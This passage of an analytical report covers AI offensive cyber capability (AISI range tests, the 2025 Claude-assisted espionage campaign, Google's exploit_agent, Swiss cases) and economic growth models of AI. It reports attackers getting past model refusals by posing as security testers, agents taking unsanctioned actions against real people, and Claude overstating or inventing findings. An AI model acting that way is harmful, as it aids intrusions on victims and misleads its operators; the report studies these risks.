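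AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments to test them and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents this as part of a rapid advance since April.

The Astra models devised an attack on a network that nobody had prepared them for. This bears on a common sceptical argument, that autonomous attacks are nothing new. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that self-spreading programs date back to 1988, and that WannaCry infected millions of systems without any AI. He is right that worms are autonomous in the narrow sense, but a worm repeats the attack its author gave it and fails wherever that attack doesn't work.

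### What a simulation leaves out

Zero Energy fully answers the objections that AISI had left a way in and that the target had hardly any security, but it only partly answers the main objection to the earlier ranges. In April AISI had promised tests with active monitoring and a real-time response to attacks. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no security team was watching and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access once someone noticed, or do serious damage. A typical run took 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a lot of time to react.

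A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test getting in from outside separately from moving around once inside. Until then, Zero Energy is better evidence of how well models can move around inside a network than of how well they can get in.

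Zorz lists several other ways the target was easier to attack than it might have been. AISI had to turn off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines' software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which could have made the attack either easier or harder. A large company has more systems for an attacker to sort through, but it also has forgotten old machines and employees who make mistakes.

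AISI thinks the models are probably more capable than its test showed. The models had no internet access during the test, and a bigger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human partner might have improved their performance. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Some evidence comes from outside simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in other tests at AISI. AISI knows of no resulting harm. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a hardened range, so a model can cause trouble outside such ranges without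 being able to beat one.

### With the safeguards on

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, so the public could not simply repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, but a whole intrusion would take many requests, which gives OpenAI's monitoring more chances to catch it. OpenAI offers a less restricted version only to security professionals it has approved.

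These protections work only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and AISI's work suggests that such models are four to six months behind the best. If that gap holds for hacking, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable abilities sometime in 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

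### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as AISI's results. Its assessment is less alarming than the title. The agency warns against taking Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

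This seems a fair reading of the evidence. Most companies have weaker defences than Zero Energy, and detection helps a company only if someone on duty can act on it.

Much of the NCSC's advice is old, such as taking unnecessary systems off the internet, replacing equipment that nobody can update, and keeping tested backups. Hutchins also argues that ordinary precautions stop even the fastest attacks and don't require AI. Zero Energy weakens that claim somewhat, because AISI had followed many standard practices and the models still got through. The biggest change in the official advice is how quickly organisations should act. The NCSC wants them to install security updates on internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)", and considers most risk assessments from 2025 or earlier out of date.

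In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He noted that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

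A supporter of the gradual view could take this as another case of AI being able to do more than it is used for. But restricted access to the best models probably partly explains the gap, and it will matter less once open models catch up. Slow institutions also have a different effect here than in the rest of the economy. An airline that takes years to reorganise its refunds department delays automation, but if it takes weeks to install a security update, an automated attacker has weeks to use the flaw.

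## Cyberattacks carried out with AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its model Claude had carried out most of the operation while people approved the main steps. A year later Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Evidence on real attacks is less complete than evidence from AISI's tests. AI companies can read what attackers asked their models to do but see little of the victims' networks, and security companies that examine the break-ins often have to guess which decisions people made.

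### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers persuaded Claude to help by posing as security professionals testing their clients' defences.

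Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign, such as looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People made the most important decisions. They chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take.

These approvals were so quick that they did little to limit the size of the campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, two and a half hours and six minutes, one operator could in principle have supervised 25 intrusions at once.

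Claude's mistakes were a bigger obstacle. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic concluded that such errors were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

There are good reasons to doubt the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic inferred it partly from the pace of the activity, which reached several operations per second. No person works that fast, but ordinary scanning software does, and the group relied heavily on existing open-source tools. The figure is also a poor measure of importance, since choosing a target takes a few seconds but determines everything that follows. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that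 others needed to check its account. Anthropic also had mixed motives. The disclosure was embarrassing because it showed that attackers had fooled Claude for some time, but it also supported the case that defenders need Claude.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the campaign was significant but unlikely to be typical. The attackers probably had government backing, and few similar cases had come to light.

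### An attack with nobody approving the steps

Google's investigators found a more autonomous system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report published on 16 November, describes how it works. The system watches for security updates to popular web software, works out which flaw each update repairs, and attacks websites that haven't installed the update, without needing anyone to approve the attack.

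In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's writers, said it was the first time Google had seen an attacker use language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the attack and breaking in. People still built the system and connected it to the models. They also seem to have steered it towards a type of victim, because the data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Notes in Russian suggest a Russian-speaking operator, but Google named no group or state.

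The server held stolen data, but it also held separate tools for guessing passwords and exploring networks, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much of the data exploit_agent obtained by itself. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more cautiously, as one set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in". Google's statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" is a broad conclusion to draw from one server, and the company sells security services. Still, the finding is good evidence that at least one attacker has stopped approving each step.

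Automated attacks also leave conspicuous traces that make them easier to detect, and some of the attack code AI writes doesn't work. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) gives an example involving code from people other than those hackers. After an update on 21 October fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

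The noise may be a more serious weakness than failed exploits, because an attacker can move on to another website when an exploit fails. Defenders who spot an attack on one organisation can warn the others.

Google also counted 22 zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, that attackers exploited in August 2026. The average was 11 a month earlier in 2026 and eight a month in 2025. If attackers exploited zero-days independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the jump is probably not just chance. But one campaign can use several flaws together, which makes large monthly swings more common than this calculation assumes.

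The count is weak evidence about autonomy because it includes attacks by people, and investigators may simply be catching more of them. Exploit_agent wouldn't add to the count because it uses flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

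### Five cases in Switzerland

On 24 November the Swiss government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. The Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reported that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five were against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *Swiss cyber chief*, notes that SRF did not explain why the count had changed.

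Four out of five can't be read as a success rate, because organisations notice and report break-ins much more often than failed attempts, and some of these victims came forward voluntarily. An agent that succeeded once in a thousand tries could produce the same figures.

The public also knows little about how autonomous the attacks were. The Swiss NCSC writes that attackers carried them out "with the assistance of an AI agent". It says such tools can find weaknesses, choose a method and plan the next step independently, but it does not say what people decided in the five cases. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or the victims.

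The agency also reported that the number of such agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) points out that this figure counts tools, not attacks. Security professionals use the same tools to test their clients' systems.

### Faster versions of old attacks

CSIS makes the best case for the gradual view of hacking, arguing that AI mostly makes existing attacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out. The security company CrowdStrike found that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, but most of those attacks relied on known methods. Part of the rise came from established groups starting to use AI, so it doesn't mean that total attacks nearly doubled.

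According to CSIS, AI helps mid-level attackers most. Unskilled criminals often can't tell when AI has given them faulty code, and the best government teams could already do most of what AI offers. The groups in between know enough to check AI's work but previously lacked the staff to attack on a large scale.

CSIS thinks the most representative case is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. One capable person directed every stage but used Claude and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and refine attacks quickly. Claude refused at first, but the attacker got past its refusals within 40 minutes.

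The Mexican case also suggests that an attack's autonomy is a poor guide to the damage it does. One person directing AI closely got into nine agencies, while the more autonomous espionage campaign had only a handful of confirmed break-ins among about 30 targets. Damage depends on what the attacker can reach and wants to do, and on how well the victim has prepared. A criminal gang may shut down a company's computers to demand a ransom, whereas a spy with the same access will try to leave everything running. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the British agency's annual review, predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but will not change their goals.

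The attacks of autumn 2026 support CSIS's view of attackers' methods. The British NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The Swiss agency describes agents using easily guessed passwords and known flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, also sees attackers mostly exploiting old, unfixed problems, though much faster and on a much larger scale.

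Many small organisations have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time, and cheap agents remove that protection. Costello expects AI to let smaller criminal groups do work that once required a specialist. Small and medium-sized companies were among the victims in Switzerland.

### From supervised to unsupervised in a year

CSIS also judged that autonomous attacks remained "largely aspirational". That was reasonable in the spring, but events have overtaken it.

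Google's statements over the year can be compared because they come from one organisation watching the same kind of activity. Mitchell's *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (2026) reports that in April, Google had not yet widely seen fully agentic attacks on a mass scale. In May, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals had planned to use the exploit widely, but their own errors probably interfered. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery of the flaw may also have prevented the attack.

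By September, agents had planned, built and run a campaign to steal login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. People were still directing such operations. Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, but it had seen one two months later.

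A supporter of the rapid view can say that attackers went from supervised to unsupervised operation in about 14 months, counting from the detection of the espionage campaign, which is less time than most industries take to choose new software. Attackers have no regulator or liability to worry about, which fits the argument that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. The evidence no longer comes only from Google. Italy's national response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours, and reports that they run in parallel without human input. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, though Otto reports that it did not appear to target anything specific.

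However, the 14-month comparison overstates the progress because the two attackers had different jobs. The spies wanted particular information from well-defended organisations and worked inside some of their networks for days. Exploit_agent's operator could target any website that had missed an update. The second job is much easier to automate because it is more repetitive and a failed attempt does the attacker almost no harm. A fair comparison would require an unsupervised agent to carry out an espionage campaign like the one in 2025, and no public report describes such a case. AISI's tests suggest that the best models may now be able to do much of that work, at least where no security team is watching.

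Autonomous attacks can fail even on easier targets. *Dark Perimeter*, a podcast from Cybersecurity Stories, describes a 2026 case in which software chose the targets and tried to break in by itself but failed. A person carried out every confirmed break-in by hand. The episode notes are thin evidence, but they suggest that attackers with autonomous tools may still do the important work themselves.

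Official forecasts have been shifting toward faster timelines. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In November, the NCSC's cyber chief warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The Swiss agency confirmed such attacks in its own country later that month.

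### Harm so far and the race to install updates

Nobody has published a reliable total for the harm AI agents have caused. Schütz reported no major outages in Switzerland. In Britain, some incidents temporarily took down online services, and others gave attackers access they could use later. Google describes criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts and running AI at the victims' expense. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. A lack of outages is weak evidence that little harm has happened, because spies try to avoid causing outages. Anthropic found signs that the 2025 group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

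AI-assisted attacks seem to be rising. In early November, British officials had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because attackers who used to work by hand may have switched to AI, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total. A count of all successful break-ins, with and without AI, would show whether the total has risen.

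The evidence on speed is better. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. A campaign that probably also relied on language models began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers gained administrator control within minutes.

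How much this speed matters depends on how quickly organisations install updates. Suppose they do so at a steady rate, with half of them finished after m days. If an attack starts t days after the update comes out, then:

share still exposed = (1/2)^(t/m)

| Half have updated after | Attack starts after 30 days | After 4 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 7 days | 5% | 67% | 91% |
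| 1 day | almost 0% | 6% | 50% |

In these illustrative figures, faster attacks do the most harm to organisations that take about a week to install updates. They used to be fairly safe and no longer are, while those that take a month were already in trouble. This is why the Swiss NCSC now wants companies to install critical updates on internet-connected systems within 24 hours. Updates can't help against a zero-day or an easily guessed password, so the agency also recommends stronger logins and putting fewer systems online.

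The British NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks partly to cheap open models and to people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. Anthropic cut off the 2025 group's access to Claude by banning its accounts. Exploit_agent can also use models that run on its operator's own machines, and no company can cut off access to those.

A 24-hour deadline leaves little time for a person to test and approve each update. Hultquist expects that security teams will need more automated defences to keep up. An organisation that would otherwise have spent years deciding whether to trust AI with its network may have to let software install updates and block intruders by itself, because attackers now use AI agents that act without human approval.

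## Economic models of AI, from slight to explosive growth

Attackers can use a new AI model within days, but national output responds more slowly because it grows only as firms hand work to AI and save money by doing so. Economists who model this process disagree widely about the result. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts for the next decade in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth. By 2035, the highest and lowest forecasts are nearly a quadrillion dollars apart, more than the world currently produces in ten years.

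The models' results differ more than the models themselves. For example, one of the most cautious estimates and one of the most dramatic recent scenarios come from almost the same equation with different inputs.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The cautious estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, treats the economy as a collection of tasks and asks how much AI cuts the cost of each. He relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving times that activity's share of GDP. If handling refunds made up 1% of GDP and AI made it 10% cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by 0.1%. For AI as a whole:

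gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

To estimate the share of tasks, Acemoglu starts with those that language models have been rated as able to help with, which make up 19.9% of American work, measured by wages. Not all of these would be worth automating. A study of computer vision found that firms could profitably automate 23% of suitable tasks within ten years, so he multiplies by that figure, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.

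For the saving, he averages two early experiments. Customer-service agents became 14% more productive with AI, and professionals took 40% less time to write documents, which gives 27%. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. The result is:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu therefore estimates that AI raises TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He then lowers this to about 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expects smaller savings on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient with several illnesses.

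Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Inputs | Share of tasks | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice the saving | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Half of suitable tasks profitable | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| All suitable tasks profitable | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All suitable tasks profitable, and labour costs fall to zero | 19.9% | 53% | 11% |

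Even the last row adds only about 1% a year. The first assumption, that AI can help with about a fifth of work, determines the result. Anyone who expects AI to do most cognitive work rejects that assumption, and changing the other two will not produce explosive growth unless the first changes too.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the largest channels, above all research. The post argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could use large amounts of computing power to make discoveries. That would add more to productivity in one year than Acemoglu estimates AI will add in ten. The objection is fair because the paper's claims are so broad, but how quickly faster research would raise GDP is a separate question.

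### How well the inputs have aged

All of Acemoglu's inputs describe AI from around 2023, and his figure of 23% for the share of suitable tasks worth automating looks the most out of date. Firms that automate a task with computer vision often have to build a system for that one task, which rarely pays in a small business. A general language model needs much less adapting, so the share should be higher.

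The 27% saving comes from two experiments in decision support, where a person still wrote the document or answered the customer and AI made them faster. An agent that finishes the whole task could save much more, at least where nobody has to check its work. But AI can also slow people down, as it did experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial. Acemoglu's figure is still a reasonable average for AI as an assistant, but it is probably too low for tasks that AI can do alone.

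The list of tasks suitable for AI has also grown. METR's time horizon has risen from minutes to about a working week since the raters made their judgments. How much this adds to growth depends on how closely the test tasks resemble ordinary jobs.

Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. In June 2026 he still expected a gain of about 0.55% over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that in April he had rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years.

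His reasons now have more to do with putting AI to use than with what it can do. In a July essay that 虎嗅网 republished in Chinese, he predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. He calls the obstacle a "last mile" problem, in which a system may handle most of a job but lack the reliability and breadth to handle all of it. His example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers still got little from the technology for another twenty years because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems.

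The example supports his point about delay, but it also shows that better reliability ended the delay. At 95% accuracy, a dictated page of 300 words contains about 15 mistakes that somebody has to find. Much of the last mile was therefore a lack of reliability, which better technology can fix. If the same is true of AI agents, the wait depends on how fast reliability improves, and it could be shorter or longer than twenty years.

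### From a forecast to a choice

Acemoglu also argues that companies are building the wrong kind of AI. He thinks human and machine intelligence differ so much that each should do what the other can't. For instance, AI could predict which students will struggle with a lesson and leave the teaching to the teacher. He wants governments to subsidise demonstrations of AI that helps workers, and to tax labour and capital equally so that firms have no tax reason to replace people.

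In October 2026 Acemoglu took this further in a series of daily questions on Twitter. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects them with replies by the economist Joshua Gans. Acemoglu first asks whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He suspects that AI agents have attacked other companies' systems because their developers trained them to score well on measures that don't fully capture what people want. In his view, such AI is brittle and will malfunction more often as people demand more of it.

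Gans answers that an AI can be both very capable and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have long feared. He describes Acemoglu's remedy as "walls" that would confine AI to safe uses, and objects that they would stop people from discovering what AI is good for. Gans argues that people have learned to manage other people's distortions and can learn to manage AI's the same way, after problems appear.

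Their disagreement matters for the growth estimate. If governments set up such barriers, AI would do a small share of tasks partly because the law required it, and slow growth wouldn't be evidence that AI couldn't do more. Acemoglu also wants democratic institutions, not just experts, to decide AI's direction. His small estimate is for the path he expects, but his recent writing is increasingly about which one people should choose.

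To test his estimate, researchers would need to measure the share of all work that people do with AI and the cost of that work, including checking and corrections. If the share passes 4.6% well before 2034 and the savings are as large as he assumed, the estimate is too low.

### One equation, three scenarios

The more dramatic scenario comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September working paper from Anthropic's research institute. They divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who make up 62% of the total, are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. Everyone else, from electricians to cleaners, does work that AI doesn't affect directly before 2030. The equation for productivity is close to Acemoglu's:

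gain in TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of tasks that AI can affect, d is how often people use it on those tasks, and a is the productivity gain from each use, in logarithms. In the substantial scenario, m is 0.30, d is 0.40 and a is 0.45, so the gain is about 3.2%. The exact calculation, which also includes faster research, gives 3.1%.

| Input or result | Acemoglu, over ten years | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
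|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 19.9% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4.6% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Labour cost saved per task | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The modest scenario almost exactly matches Acemoglu's estimate but arrives by 2030. The extreme scenario's productivity gain is 20 times his and comes in three and a half years instead of ten, so the average annual gain is nearly 60 times as large. In the extreme scenario's fastest year, AI adds 13.4 percentage points to GDP growth, about 200 times Acemoglu's annual gain in productivity. This ratio is higher because it uses the fastest year instead of the average and includes growth from the extra capital that firms build.

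The full results for the start of 2030 are as follows. Wages and GDP are relative to what they would have been without AI.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
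| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic may benefit if people think AI is transformative, but the paper publishes every input, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own. The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, and the median answers produce a result close to the substantial scenario. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

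Because m and d always appear multiplied together, the model gives the same result for very capable AI that few people use and mediocre AI that everyone uses. Suppose AI could do all cognitive work by 2030, as a supporter of the rapid view might expect, but firms used it for only 6.4% of that work. AI would then do 4% of all tasks, as in the modest scenario. Anton Korinek likewise told NPR that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026).

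All the scenarios start from mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14% of tasks and people used it roughly a tenth of the times they did those tasks, so AI was doing 1.4% of all tasks. That share would have to double about every nine and a half months to reach 30% by the start of 2030. If m and d both follow S-curves, as the economists assume, then by January 2028 AI would be doing 2.2% of all tasks in the modest scenario, 3.9% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one.

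A careful survey of working time could distinguish those figures two years before the GDP differences reach their full size. GDP in the three scenarios diverges almost entirely after 2027, so today's unremarkable economic statistics are consistent with all of them.

The same curves also give some reason to think Acemoglu's estimate is too low. If the modest scenario's curves continued beyond 2030, AI would be doing about 11% of all tasks by the start of 2034, more than twice his figure.

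### The work AI can't do

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on nearly a third of all tasks, yet TFP rises by only 13.4%. Tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest, as in the bottleneck formula. How much they do so depends on how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. Korinek and colleagues set this "elasticity of substitution" at 0.5, which means tasks mostly complement each other. For example, a property developer gains little from more contract reviews without more builders.

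At this setting, if AI made a share x of all costs disappear while wages and the price of capital stayed the same, productivity would rise to at most:

1/(1 − x)²

This is the bottleneck formula squared, because people can partly switch to whatever has become cheap. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the tasks that people did before, and labour accounts for 60% of costs, so x is 0.18. Even if AI did all those tasks at no cost, productivity would rise by only 49%. If it did every cognitive task in the economy at no cost, x would be 0.37 and productivity would rise to about 2.6 times its current level. That would be an enormous change, but growth would slow as the economy approached that limit.

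The tasks that people still do also become more valuable. In the extreme scenario, the wages of electricians, nurses' aides and builders are a third higher than they would have been, because the economy needs more of their work and can't easily replace it. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. With capable robots, builders would face the same competition as managers, and growth could continue for longer.

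Estimates of the elasticity fall both below and above one. Researchers could test them by measuring spending on tasks that AI has already made cheaper. If AI made contract reviews ten times cheaper and the elasticity were 0.5, clients would order about three times as many and spend about a third as much in total. If the elasticity were above one, they would spend more than before, and bottlenecks would restrain growth much less. Total spending on translation or routine programming may therefore be better evidence about long-run growth than another benchmark would be.

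### Sixty trillion dollars of machines

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32% but productivity rises by only 13%. Most of the difference comes from extra capital. Firms build data centres and other equipment to take over work from people, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI.

So much extra capital is hard to believe on such a short schedule. At the model's ratio of capital to output, it is worth about 2.2 times America's GDP in 2024, or more than $60 trillion. Building it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would cost about $18 trillion a year, compared with nearly $1 trillion a year now spent on AI infrastructure.

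Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that investors around the world can finance computing equipment and that firms can build it in a year or two. Falling chip prices would help too, since the model doesn't distinguish chips from buildings or lorries, and a dollar will buy much more computing power in 2029 than now. Still, the 15% growth rate depends on an investment boom as well as better AI.

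Workers could also lose out if the boom failed to happen. Automation moves work from people to machines, and if machines are scarce, their owners can charge more for them. If the supply of capital is inflexible enough, the average wage falls below what it would have been without AI, even though productivity has risen. Acemoglu calls automation that displaces people while saving little "so-so automation".

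### Assisting workers or replacing them

The model has a separate input for how often AI does a task without a worker rather than helping one do it. AI replaces the worker in half of the cases where people use it in the modest scenario, three quarters in the substantial scenario and nine tenths in the extreme one. This distinction is close to the one between decision support and autonomous operation, although an AI could do a task by itself while someone watched.

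To a first approximation, this input has no effect on TFP. A refund that costs 36% less to process adds the same amount to productivity whether a clerk works faster with AI or an agent does the job alone. But the input has a large effect on who gets the money and how much capital firms want. The paper's approximate equations imply that if AI only assisted workers in the substantial scenario, output per worker would rise by about 5% instead of 9%, and average wages by about 4.5% instead of 2%. Autonomy raises output more because it frees people for other work and gives firms a reason to buy more machines, but workers get a smaller share of the gain.

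Replacing workers causes unemployment in the model because changing occupation is slow. Among unemployed cognitive workers who found a job in the 2010s, 19% moved to the other group, while 11% of job-finders from that group moved into cognitive work. The economists calculate from these rates that, in normal times, searching outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as searching within it. They cut this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one because they expect switching to be harder when many people attempt it at once. Managers and professionals also switch much less often than sales and office staff.

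The 12% unemployment rate in the extreme scenario therefore results from fast AI combined with other assumptions that are bad for workers. One is that AI creates no new tasks for people, although new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 and appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. With more new tasks and easier job changes, the same AI would put fewer people out of work.

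### Faster research and full automation

Innovation has little effect in the model. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research. If AI makes GDP 5% larger, research gets 5% more resources, and productivity growth from new ideas rises from 1.00% a year to at most 1.05%. Ideas also get harder to find. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, because the benefits take decades to build up.

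This partly answers the complaint that Acemoglu left out research. Over ten years, somewhat larger research budgets would not have changed his estimate much. But it doesn't answer the rapid view's argument about recursive self-improvement. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but never improve AI. The economists set AI's progress in advance, so anyone who expects such a feedback loop has to represent it by raising the number of tasks AI can affect or the gain on each. The economists acknowledge that their model can't produce such an explosion and that their innovation effect is probably too small.

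METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which concerns the connection that the economic model leaves out. A better test of the assumption would measure whether each generation of AI takes over more kinds of work than the last, and whether AI's own contribution to research explains the increase.

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a 2024 paper in which Korinek and Suh model a scenario where AI automates all work within 20 years. In that scenario, annual economic growth rises about tenfold, to 18%, and wages fall by around 85%.

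Both results follow when machines can do every task. As long as some tasks need people, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because there aren't enough workers to do those tasks. Without that limit, doubling the machines doubles output, and the economy can use that output to build still more machines. Wages fall because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

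In the 2026 model, by contrast, automating cognitive work raises builders' pay by a third. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on whether any essential work remains that only people can do. Growth rates alone won't show this, since an economy growing at 15% could be heading for either result. The pay of people whose work AI still can't do would be a better early sign, because it should keep rising until machines can replace them too.

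### Agents that work together

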